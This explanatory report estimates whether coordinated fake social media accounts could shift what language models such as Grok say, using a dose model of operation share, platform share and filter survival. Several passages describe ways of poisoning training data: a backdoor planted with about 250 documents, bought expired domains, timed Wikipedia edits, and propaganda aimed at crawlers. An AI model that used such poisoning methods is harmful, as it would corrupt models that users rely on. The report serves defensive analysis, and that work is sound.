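# Coordinated inauthentic accounts and the values of language models trained on social media

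## What coordinated inauthentic accounts are and how they could reach a model

Coordinated inauthentic accounts are social media accounts that one organiser runs together while hiding who runs them or that they are linked. The usual aim is to make an opinion look more common than it is. A single campaign is called an operation. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that operations are run by governments, political parties, private companies, civil society groups and individuals who do it for money.

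Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, learn from enormous amounts of text, which can include social media posts. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts may therefore be writing a small part of a model's training data, intentionally or not. The clearest case is X, formerly Twitter, because the company that develops Grok also owns the platform. Whether the fake posts could change what a model says about a politician or a country, or how it behaves in general, depends mostly on how many there are.

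### Fake accounts, bots and real crowds

Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in July 2018, while announcing further action against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose accounts had posed as American users before the 2016 presidential election. That October, *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook* (Gleicher and Rodriguez, 2018) described it as groups of accounts or pages that together try to "mislead others about who they are" and about their activities. The company, now called Meta, has since narrowed the term. Its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy reserves it for sophisticated deception in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators try to evade detection or to look authentic. The policy has dropped an earlier requirement that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate.

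Accounts are inauthentic when they deceive people about who is behind them. Their posts can be true, as Musulan and colleagues point out, and an operation could in principle post only accurate statements from invented people. The motive doesn't have to be political either. Most of the inauthentic activity that Facebook saw in 2018 was spam, which people typically post for money.

A bot is an account whose posting is automated, and many bots are harmless. X's *About automated account labels* gives the example of bots that help people find vaccine appointments. Many inauthentic accounts are run by people instead. The Internet Research Agency paid staff to post, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, use it as their main example of a human-driven operation.

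Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people, and either bots or paid posters can do it. *Keeping it Authentic* (2024) recounts how South Korea's intelligence service did this during the 2012 presidential election. *QAnon Propaganda on Twitter as Information Warfare* (2022) cites earlier work on astroturfing to show that people run at least part of most such campaigns, so researchers who look only for automation will miss much of this activity.

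Genuine grassroots coordination can look like inauthentic coordination from outside. In June 2020 teenagers on TikTok coordinated to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, with no intention of going. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reports that Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users. X's *Authenticity* policy (2025) makes roughly the same distinction. It bans running several accounts that post near-identical content or inflate a topic's prominence, but allows "authentically coordinating with others" for or against a cause.

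Some accounts are hard to classify. Jakesch et al. (2021), in *Trend Alert*, studied campaigns in an Indian general election in which a central organisation told real supporters what to post and when. Other people hide their identity for good reasons, such as the participants in the Arab Spring, mentioned by Mannocci and colleagues, who did so to avoid government surveillance. Removing coordinated posts and accounts with hidden owners from training data will therefore exclude some activists and dissidents as well as influence operations.

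### How a post becomes part of a model

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model processes a very long stream of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts each one from those before it. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that really came next slightly more probable. The procedure doesn't check who wrote a sentence or whether it is true. If the training text praises one airline more often than another, the model becomes more likely to produce praise for the first.

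The result is a base model, which continues a text in whatever voice it started in. Developers then turn the model into an assistant through post-training, using example conversations and judgements of its answers. They train it to respond helpfully, decline some requests and, in many cases, avoid taking sides on contested subjects.

Data poisoning means putting material into a training set to change how the resulting model behaves. An operation meant only to influence voters is not poisoning in this strict sense, but the training algorithm processes its posts in the same way, so their effect on the model does not depend on the operation's motive.

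### Human readers and machine readers

A post can persuade only the people who see it, which has severely limited influence operations. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their timelines during the 2016 campaign. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts. In the last month before the election, the median user saw no posts from these accounts in any given week, and posts from national news media outnumbered the Russian ones by about 25 to one. The users who saw the most Russian posts were strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes.

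Little of this carries over to a model. Software that collects training text can copy a post that nobody read, and that post supplies as many tokens as a viral post of the same length. An operation that failed completely as propaganda may therefore be undiminished as training data, unless the developer weights posts by engagement or discards those with none. Conversely, a post that reached half a country is still one post, and the developer may remove its thousands of identical reposts as duplicates. If copies remain, their repetitiveness does not stop a model from training on them. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) argues that models may take in even more troll-farm text than people do, because they do not get bored.

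Some operators may already be writing for the software that gathers text for language models. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites that figure to explain why the developers of one language model filtered Russian-language text with special care. Schroeder and colleagues infer that this software is the network's main audience, because the network's pages are clumsy, few humans visit them, and the same articles appear across hundreds of domains. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, since a cheap propaganda network that failed to find readers would look much the same.

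### From bots to poisoned datasets

People used fake accounts to influence machines before language models existed. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010) describes a "Twitter bomb" against Martha Coakley, a candidate for the US Senate, in which a burst of tweets pushed a web page to the top of Google's results for her name. For most of the following decade, though, research focused on human audiences.

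*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017), published in *Nature Communications* in 2018, is the best-known study of that period. The researchers collected 13.6 million tweets that linked to articles from 120 low-credibility sources between May 2016 and March 2017, and scored accounts with Botometer, a program that estimates how automated an account is. In a random sample of accounts that had shared such links, Botometer labelled 6% as bots, but those accounts had posted 31% of the tweets. Bots were especially common in the first seconds after an article appeared, and they tended to mention users with many followers. People reposted the bots' links about as readily as links from other people. The 31% figure covers only tweets linking to low-credibility sources, and it depends on how accurately Botometer identifies bots.

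Machine learning researchers had shown many times that a small amount of hostile data could plant errors in a model, but they had mostly assumed an attacker who could already edit the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get such data into a training set. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and by the time someone training a model downloads the images, some of the domains have lapsed and are for sale. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two such datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. Training sets also draw on periodic copies of Wikipedia, and a malicious edit that is live when a copy is taken stays in the copy even if volunteers revert it minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could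 have tampered with 6.5% of English articles this way, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attempt below that.

Carlini and colleagues did not alter any dataset, and they found no signs that anyone else had altered the two image datasets they searched. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study adopted its recommended defence, digital fingerprints that reveal when a file has changed. The Wikipedia finding is the one relevant to social media, because a platform that suspends a network of fake accounts in June does not remove their posts from a copy that a developer took in May.

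Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) have since joined the two lines of research in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied comment sections on ordinary websites as a way into training data, and explicitly compared the method to a propaganda campaign aimed at crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) and eventually at models.

### What an operation could change

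The most modest target is an opinion, meaning the answer a model favours about a particular issue, person, company or country. For example, Graf and colleagues tested whether models favoured Boeing over Airbus. They took a sentence that praised Boeing at Airbus's expense, swapped the two names, and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability.

A disposition is a broader tendency that shows across many situations, such as honesty, hostility or deference to authority. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a loose precedent. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours in 2016 because exchanges with trolls had led it to post inflammatory and offensive tweets. But the trolls were interacting directly with a running chatbot, so hostile posts among trillions of pretraining tokens would not necessarily have the same effect.

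A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from its training data and shows only in response to a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Souly and colleagues, whose 2025 experiments Graf and colleagues cite, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant one, regardless of the size of the model or its training set. This is probably because no other text in the training set shows what should follow a rare trigger, whereas an opinion about Boeing has to compete with everything else that people have written about Boeing. The number of planted documents therefore seems the natural measure for a backdoor, while their share of the training text seems a better starting point for an opinion or a disposition.

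### The chain from post to answer

That share is the dose, the fraction of all training tokens that the operation wrote. It is approximately

$$d = v \times s \times k$$

where $v$ is the operation's share of the platform's posts, $s$ is the platform's share of the training tokens, and $k$ is the rate at which the operation's posts survive into the training set, relative to ordinary posts. If filters keep one ordinary post in ten and one operation post in twenty, $k$ is 0.5. The exact expression is $s \times kv/(1-v+kv)$, because removing fake posts also shrinks the platform's total, but for a small $v$ the difference is negligible. The formula also treats posts as equally long. An operation that posts short slogans has a smaller share of the tokens than of the posts.

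The final shift in the model's answers is then

$$\Delta = f(d) \times r$$

where $f(d)$ is the base model's response to the dose and $r$ is retention, the part of the shift that remains after post-training. The structure resembles that of Graf and colleagues, who multiplied the chances that a page accepts outside comments, that a crawler captures the comment and that filters keep it, and then trained models to measure the response. Because the quantities multiply, a zero anywhere ends the matter. Errors multiply too: if $v$, $s$ and $k$ are each uncertain by a factor of three, the dose is uncertain by a factor of up to 27 in either direction.

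The share $v$ can be tiny because platforms are huge. Even an operation large enough to make the news may produce a negligible fraction of all posts, though its share of posts on a narrow subject can be far higher. The share also excludes the new text that real people write when they answer or paraphrase a fake account, even though that text carries the account's message.

A developer can prevent or limit the accounts' influence on a model by not training on the platform's posts, or by giving them little weight relative to books, code and web pages. Companies that don't own the platform may also lack access to its firehose, the complete stream of its public posts. Grok's developer does not face that barrier, but owning the posts doesn't prove that it trains on many of them.

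Survival depends on what happens between posting and training. The platform may delete the accounts before anyone copies their posts, deduplication may reduce a thousand identical messages to one, and quality filters may remove what is left. A developer can also apply a provenance filter, which keeps, drops or down-weights text based on who posted it, where and when, rather than what it says. Still, $k$ can exceed 1, because ordinary posts are often fragmentary and full of slang, and a filter that selects for complete sentences may keep a larger share of an operation's text than of everyone else's.

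Even a large dose may produce little response, because genuine text on the same subject can outweigh it. A base model can also learn to reproduce a slogan in the setting where it appeared, such as an angry thread of short posts, without favouring the slogan's message when someone asks a neutral question. This is one reason to measure $f(d)$ by experiment rather than assume that a model's opinions change in proportion to the share of posts.

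Post-training is the last stage that can block the accounts' influence. If developers train the assistant to give balanced answers on the subject, the shift in the base model may never reach users, and $r$ is close to zero. If their examples neither cover the subject nor teach a more general habit that applies to it, there is less reason to expect the shift to disappear.

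## How large an organised operation can be

The first quantity in the dose is $v$, the operation's share of the platform's posts. Occasionally a platform or a leak makes an operation's posts public, and researchers can count them. More often only the number of accounts is public, and then

$$v \approx \frac{n \times p}{P}$$

where $n$ is the number of accounts actually posting, $p$ is how many posts each one makes per day, and $P$ is the number of posts on the whole platform per day. The period matters as well. An operation that wrote 0.4% of a platform's posts for three months wrote only 0.01% of a ten-year archive, if the platform's volume stayed level.

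### Counting an operation's posts

The best-known archive covers Russia's Internet Research Agency. Twitter released it on 17 October 2018 with a smaller Iranian set. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter shares millions of tweets linked to Russia and Iran* (2018), the release covered 3,841 Russian accounts, 770 Iranian ones and 10 million tweets. DFRLab's researchers saw the archive shortly before its release, and their *#TrollTracker* analysis attributes more than nine million of those tweets, posted from 2013 to 2018, to the Russian accounts.

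Those accounts wrote far more in Russian than in English, especially in late 2014 and early 2015, when Russia was fighting in Ukraine and facing anti-corruption protests at home. In English they posted about the 2016 US election, the Brexit referendum, terrorist attacks and gun control, often taking both sides. After a mass shooting in December 2015, two accounts used the same hashtag to argue opposite positions on gun-free zones.

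Nine million tweets is an average of about 2,300 per account, and a little over 4,000 a day for the whole operation. If Twitter carried roughly 500 million tweets a day in those years, the operation's share, $v$, was around 0.001%, or one tweet in 100,000. The 500 million figure is rounded, but the share would still be tiny if it were off by a factor of two.

The Chinese government has operated on a much larger scale. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, studied posts that government workers write while posing as ordinary citizens. They extracted 43,757 such posts from leaked emails of the propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people. Workers had sent the posts to the office to claim credit for them. More than 200 government agencies had written nearly all of the posts, and the researchers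 found no sign of automation. About 80% were cheerleading, such as praise for revolutionary martyrs. In a random sample of 200, none argued with the government's critics or taunted a foreign country.

The researchers estimated the national total from the leak, which contained 30,215 posts from one year. They knew of 1,031 accounts in the district that existed only for this work, and 202 of them appeared in the leak. They therefore multiplied the 30,215 posts by 1,031/202 and got 154,216, or 0.531 per internet user in the district. They extended this rate to the surrounding province, Jiangxi, and then to the whole country, which gave 448 million posts a year. Slightly more than half were comments on government websites. The other 212 million went to commercial sites, which carried about 80 billion posts a year, so $v$ was about 0.26%, or one post in 380. The article gives one in 178, which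 would be right only if all 448 million posts were on commercial sites.

The scaling also uses two different figures for Jiangxi's internet users. King and colleagues multiplied the district's rate by about 20 million to get Jiangxi's total, then divided that total by 14.7 million to get Jiangxi's rate. This raised the rate from 0.531 to 0.7255 posts per user. Applying 0.531 directly to the country's 618 million internet users gives 328 million posts a year and a $v$ of about 0.19%.

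A larger uncertainty comes from using one district, Zhanggong, to represent all of China. Zhanggong has an unusual revolutionary history, which might affect how much its officials post. Other bodies, such as the Communist Youth League, may also run similar efforts that the researchers could not measure. Still, either estimate is about two hundred times the Internet Research Agency's share of Twitter. A state directing its own officials to post on domestic platforms is probably close to the largest operation that one organiser has managed.

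### Counting accounts instead

On 27 August 2026 X announced that it had found a Chinese network posting against AI data centres. X suspected 200,000 accounts of being inauthentic, but *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that only 200 of them had posted in ways that X thought could manipulate the American debate on AI and energy. According to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*, the posts warned that data centres raise household electricity bills and strain the grids of nearby towns, and included AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators making large profits while families paid. X published some examples but no list of accounts, and did not explain what the other 199,800 were posting.

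The reported figures are for accounts, not posts, so any estimate of $v$ depends on a guess about how often each account posts. Suppose X carries 500 million posts a day and each account posts ten times a day. The 200 accounts would then write 0.0004% of the platform's posts, and the full 200,000 would write 0.4%.

Earlier cases suggest that most accounts in such a network do little. Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, lists two that Twitter disclosed before its renaming:

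| Disclosure | Main accounts | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, August 2019: Hong Kong protests | 936 | about 200,000 spam-heavy accounts |
| Twitter, 2020: Hong Kong protests and pro-Beijing narratives | 23,750 | about 150,000 amplifiers |
| X, August 2026: US data centres | about 200 | about 200,000, mostly unexplained |

Twitter said in 2019 that it was suspending the larger group before the accounts became "substantially active". The 2020 amplifiers existed to spread posts by the main accounts, and reposting adds little new text. Multiplying a network's total number of accounts by the output of its busiest accounts would therefore greatly overstate $v$.

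In August 2023 Meta removed thousands of accounts and pages belonging to Spamouflage, a China-linked network that it called the largest known cross-platform covert influence operation. Meta found the network on more than 50 platforms and connected it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Google, which tracks the same network under another name, had closed more than 100,000 of its accounts by January 2023. The total number of takedowns gives a rough idea of the organiser's resources, but $v$ has to be worked out separately for each platform. Zhang cites a July 2026 report by the research company Graphika that the network was still using fake accounts on Facebook and X.

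These figures include only what the companies caught and chose to disclose. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote that the Chinese government had "a pool of 5–10 million accounts" registered before X restricted sign-ups. That is 25 to 50 times the size of the August network. However, Bier gave the number in a reply to a question on X, not in a published analysis.

Even the released archives are incomplete. In an announcement quoted by SC Magazine, Twitter described the 2018 data as all "public, nondeleted" tweets from the accounts, so anything the operators had already deleted is missing. The National Security Archive (2019) notes that Twitter also hid the names of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, in case some belonged to real people or had been hacked. Researchers can still count those accounts' tweets in the public version, but a developer could not use it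 to find the accounts by name and remove their posts from other copies of Twitter data.

### What fake accounts cost and how many survive

Researchers can estimate how much fake activity platforms miss by buying some and seeing how much the platforms remove. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) did this in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which has run such experiments since 2019. Between September and November 2025 they registered 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts, and paid ten commercial providers to promote them.

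The providers used 30,011 accounts to deliver 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. Most of this is useless as training data, because likes and views contain no text and shares repeat existing posts. Only the comments, less than a fifth of the purchase, were new writing.

The published cost of the main experiment is €252, but the report gives the same total for a separate test with advertisements. The items listed for the advertising test add up to €251, so the figure is probably for that test. The main experiment can't have cost much more, because the researchers' ten cryptocurrency payments to providers came to about $230. In the advertising test, they paid €121 for 17,442 comments, or 0.7 cents each.

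The researchers also looked up what fake accounts sell for, averaging across three online markets, and later checked what the platforms had removed:

| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |
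| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |

(The report gives two figures for TikTok. It also puts X's removal of accounts at 82% in one place and "approximately half" in another.)

On average the platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. When the researchers reported a sample of the surviving accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them, and X removed 2.5%. Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended accounts that the researchers had created automatically, but automated registration worked on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X.

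Many platforms ask new users to confirm a phone number, and sellers offer that confirmation in a separate market. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues took the prices from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which covers more than 500 manipulation services. The cheapest confirmation cost a few cents on any platform, and the price for X fell between 2024 and 2025. Accounts already set up to run advertisements cost much more than ordinary ones.

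At 1.3 euro cents each, 200,000 fake X accounts would cost €2,600, so price hardly limits the number of accounts in an operation. Suspensions limit it more, because the operator has to keep replacing lost accounts. But an account suspended in its fifth week has already been posting for a month, and on VKontakte the fake engagement stayed up after the accounts that produced it were gone.

A simple way to correct takedown figures is to divide the number of accounts caught by the share the platform usually catches. This would multiply the count by 1.2 for X, where the removal rate was 82%, and by 25 for TikTok, where it was 4%. But these rates come from cheap accounts on sale to anyone, and a state that manages its accounts carefully probably loses a smaller share. The factor of 1.2 for X is therefore best treated as a minimum, particularly since detectors also make errors.

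### Accounts run with AI

When people write the posts, their working hours limit $p$. The Chinese programme needed staff in hundreds of agencies. Language models remove much of that limit. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested this with a system that needed no human work after set-up. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the posts, and a commercial service published them on every platform in the experiment.

Real operators have started to automate too. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They also invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants, and generated images about data centres. Engadget found the same images among the examples that X published in August.

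An operation can become more automated without posting more from each account. Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, compared accounts from 2018–2023 with newer ones for the NATO centre. The older bots posted in bulk, used many hashtags and mostly interacted with each other. The newer ones post less, vary their wording, and comment under posts by journalists and influencers. An operator using the newer approach needs more accounts to reach the same $v$, but the comments look more like ordinary conversation.

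So far, AI seems to have sped up familiar kinds of operation more than it has created new ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) argues that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains uncertain. Neither gives a post count that could be converted to $v$.

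An older study by researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and two other German institutions searched nearly 15 million X accounts for AI-generated portraits and found 7,723, or 0.052%, according to The Decoder's *X accounts with AI-generated photos mostly spread political and financial slop*. More than half of these accounts were created in 2023, sometimes hundreds within hours. Nine months later, X had suspended more than half of them. The search could recognise portraits from only one image generator, StyleGAN 2, so it missed accounts with newer kinds of AI-generated image, a stolen photograph or no photograph.

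### Why bot counts disagree

Estimates of how many bots are on Twitter or X range from under 5% to more than 40%, largely because they measure different things. This makes it risky to use one of them as $v$.

The lowest figure came from Twitter, which used to tell investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetisable daily active users", meaning accounts that logged in on a given day through a website or app that could show them advertisements. Programs that posted through Twitter's data interface were not shown advertisements, so the count largely excluded them. Twitter also did not class harmless bots as "false or spam".

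In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) estimated that an average of about 20% of users were bots across datasets on seven subjects, including elections, the coronavirus pandemic and two superhero films. The share peaked at 43% for the 2020 US election. The datasets contained roughly 5 billion tweets by 200 million users, and a program called BotHunter labelled each user as a bot or a human. Ng and Carley count harmless bots too, such as one that posted public health updates. Other researchers whom they quote count only "malicious automated agents", which would give a lower number from the same data.

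Ng and Carley note that their average matches Elon Musk's 2022 claim that at least 20% of Twitter's users were bots. The match means little, because Musk meant the whole platform and they sampled users discussing particular events. Their results also varied a lot from event to event.

Counting posts changes the answer again, since bots often post more than people do, as Shao and colleagues found for links to low-credibility articles.

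Bots belong to many different owners, so even a perfect count of them would not give $v$. Accounts like those the NATO centre rented mostly promote cryptocurrency scams and advertising. But some of the rented accounts on X had also reposted attacks on the Biden administration, and some on Facebook followed Indian politicians or pages critical of Argentina's president. On several platforms, rented accounts promoted videos and posts about China's military strength. Only a fraction of their posts would count towards any one operation, and some of those operations have opposing aims.

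The number of bots isn't an upper limit on $v$ either. King and colleagues found no bots behind the Chinese government's posts, so a perfect bot detector would have put that operation's share at zero.

### Share of the platform and share of a topic

An operation that barely registers on a platform can still write much of what the platform contains about one subject. If $q_o$ is the fraction of the operation's posts on that subject and $q_p$ is the fraction of all posts on it, then the operation's share of the topic is

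$$v_{\text{topic}} = v \times \frac{q_o}{q_p}.$$

If an operation about the size of the Internet Research Agency's writes 5,000 of a platform's 500 million daily posts, $v$ is 0.001%. If all of those posts concern a national election that attracts 5 million posts a day, the operation writes 0.1% of the discussion. If they all concern a planned power line that attracts 10,000 posts a day, including the operation's own, it writes half.

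Real cases show similar concentrations. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles discussing the incident and judged 22% of them inauthentic. The inauthentic profiles, which deflected blame from Russia and played down the incident's seriousness, numbered only about 800, or one for every 250,000 users in Ng and Carley's data. The 22% is a share of profiles rather than posts, and it depends on Cyabra's proprietary methods, but the gap between these two proportions would still be large if Cyabra's estimate were considerably wrong.

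On a smaller scale, the NATO centre bought an average of 139 comments for each of its 126 posts. The posts came from new accounts with no real audience, so the bought comments probably made up nearly all the comments under them. King and colleagues similarly think that a large proportion of the comments on Chinese government websites are fabricated.

Concentration in time has the same effect. The 43,757 leaked posts from Zhanggong spanned almost two years, but more than 18,000 of them came in a single burst around Qingming, a festival to honour the dead that the government considers a likely time for protests. During that burst, government workers' share of posts about the festival must have been far above their yearly average.

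Some operations crowd out posts about a topic without expressing any view on it. During the protests against China's pandemic lockdowns in November 2022, people who searched Twitter for the names of Chinese cities found pornography, escort advertisements and gambling spam. Bier later blamed the Chinese government for floods of this kind. In training data, such spam would reduce witnesses' share of the posts mentioning those cities, though it would not teach a model the government's opinions.

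Language can also narrow a topic. The Internet Research Agency posted 0.001% of all tweets, but most of its tweets were in Russian, and only a small part of Twitter was in Russian. Its share of Russian-language posts about Ukraine in early 2015 must have been many times higher. That share is more useful than the agency's share of all tweets for estimating the effect on a model's answer about Ukraine, although the dose still depends on the share of all tweets.

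### Stories placed in established media

Operators also get text published outside social media, and $v$ does not include that text. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts of a Russian and an Iranian operation, both described in its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that the false stories these operations placed in established media appeared to have reached more people than their fake social media accounts had.

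The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US–Iran war to small and midsize publications. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

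The Russian operators set up a research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who employed them. In Peru, the operators impersonated an education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report on one event prompted a member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. Some of this account comes from the operators' own reports to their superiors, and OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI also sees only operations that use its products.

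The comparison between articles and accounts may be different for a language model, because fake accounts can supply far more text, even if hardly anyone reads it. The Internet Research Agency's accounts produced 4,000 posts in an average day. At 25 words each, those posts contain about as much text as a hundred articles of 1,000 words. But the articles appear under the names of real publications, and a filter that removes suspicious social media accounts from the training data would not remove them.

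## How much platform text enters training and what filtering removes

The other two quantities in the dose are $s$, the platform's share of the training tokens, and $k$, the rate at which the operation's posts survive filtering relative to ordinary posts. Grok's developer has published neither, but public documents and experiments on open datasets help narrow down both.

### What Grok's developer discloses

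The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training data. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), published on 8 July, six days before the model's European release, lists "social media posts" among the sources. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is an update published on 12 August under the company's new name. It keeps the old title but covers Grok 4.6, which the company made by training Grok 4.5 further. The update names X posts as a source and gives X as an example of the sites that may have supplied the most crawled content. The July version's examples were research repositories, patent databases and similar sites.

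Both versions put the text data at more than 10 trillion tokens. That is the highest option on the EU's form, so the real total could be several times larger. Neither version gives the share that came from X.

According to both versions, the company filtered its data for quality and safety. The August version also mentions deduplication, but only for "other publicly available datasets", which may or may not include X posts. The company also uses keyword rules and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to screen out illegal content. Neither version mentions checking whether the accounts behind the posts are authentic. A complaint about electricity prices from a fake American account is neither illegal nor unsafe, so the described filters would probably keep it.

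The company does not train on posts by X users who have opted out. This slightly increases an operation's share, because some genuine users opt out and an operation has no reason to. If the people who opt out write a fraction $o$ of ordinary posts, $k$ rises by a factor of $1/(1-o)$, which is 1.11 when $o$ is 10%. X also withholds posts from private accounts. It may share everyone else's public posts with the developer, along with their profiles and engagement figures, so the developer has some of the information it would need to judge an account.

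### How much text X can supply

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and with it X, which xAI had acquired the year before. In a filing for its sale of shares to the public, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company put X's volume at about 350 million posts a day. (The estimates of $v$ in the previous section used 500 million. With the newer figure, an operation's share comes out about 1.4 times as high.)

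A post of 25 words is roughly 35 tokens, so 350 million posts would contain about 12 billion tokens a day, or 4.5 trillion a year. The supply of new text is probably well below that, because SpaceX's count includes reposts, media and interactions with Grok. SpaceX gives no breakdown, but according to Social Media Today, X reported 500 million posts a day in 2023: 100 million original posts, 100 million replies, and 300 million quotes and reposts. If the proportions have stayed the same, there are now 140 million original posts and replies a day, containing about 5 billion tokens, or 1.8 trillion a year. This estimate excludes the text people add when they quote a post.

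X could therefore fill a large part of a 10-trillion-token training set within a few years, and the developer's choices determine how much it actually fills. If $R$ is the raw supply, $h$ the fraction that the developer keeps, $m$ the number of times the model trains on it, and $T$ the total number of training tokens, then

$$s = \frac{R \times h \times m}{T}.$$

For a training set of 20 trillion tokens and a single pass over the posts, the formula gives these values of $s$:

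| Fraction of originals and replies kept | One year of posts | Five years of posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09% | 0.45% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 9% | 45% |

The filing does little to narrow this range. In it, SpaceX warns investors that a fall in the volume or quality of X's content could affect the development of its AI product, which "in part utilizes data and user-generated content" from the platform. But SpaceX promotes the 350 million daily posts mainly as live information that keeps Grok's answers current, and Grok can search X's posts without having been trained on them.

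Other companies' disclosures are no more precise. Meta's 2025 model card for Llama 4 lists public Facebook and Instagram posts among the training sources but does not give their share of the training data. In 2024, Google and OpenAI announced deals for access to Reddit's posts, also without giving the posts' share of training tokens.

Open datasets are more informative. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released *Dolma*, an open dataset of about three trillion tokens. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that in one version, 2.9% of the tokens came from Reddit, 74.6% from web pages in Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, and 0.1% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. About 3% is a reasonable but weak starting point for $s$ on X. Reddit posts tend to be longer than X posts, which makes them easier to use, but a company that owns a platform and advertises its data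 as a competitive advantage may use more of it.

### How cleaning treats short posts

Most cleaning tools were made for web pages, which are much longer than posts. The heuristic filters for Dolma 3, a newer collection from the Allen Institute, use simple rules to reject documents from blocklisted addresses and documents with unusual lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model, which many later developers adapted, excluded any document under 50 words, twice the length of the 25-word post assumed above.

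*The German Commons* (2025), which describes a collection of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, reports that quality filtering removed 46% of the initial data, mostly very short texts and texts not in German. A developer that applied such rules to each X post as a separate document would lose most posts, genuine or fake. To keep a useful amount, it would have to relax the length rule or join posts into threads.

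Repetition rules detect repeated text within a single document. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) quotes the reason Gopher's developers gave for introducing theirs: "excessive repetition is often linked with uninformative content". Such a rule would remove a post that repeats a slogan ten times, but not ten posts from different accounts that each contain the slogan once.

Deduplication deals with copies in different documents. For exact copies, software computes a short fingerprint of every document and keeps one document per fingerprint. For near-copies, it splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and measures how many runs two documents share:

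$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of runs, and the software treats the documents as copies if $J$ is above a chosen threshold. (Comparing every pair in full would take too long, so in practice it compares small samples of the runs.) $J$ is 0.99 for two 1,000-word articles that differ by one word in the middle, but only 0.62 for two 25-word posts with the same difference. To remove near-copies of posts, a developer therefore needs a lower threshold than it uses for articles.

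Paraphrases share few word sequences of any length, so a developer has to compare meanings to find them. This risks deleting posts by real people who happen to agree.

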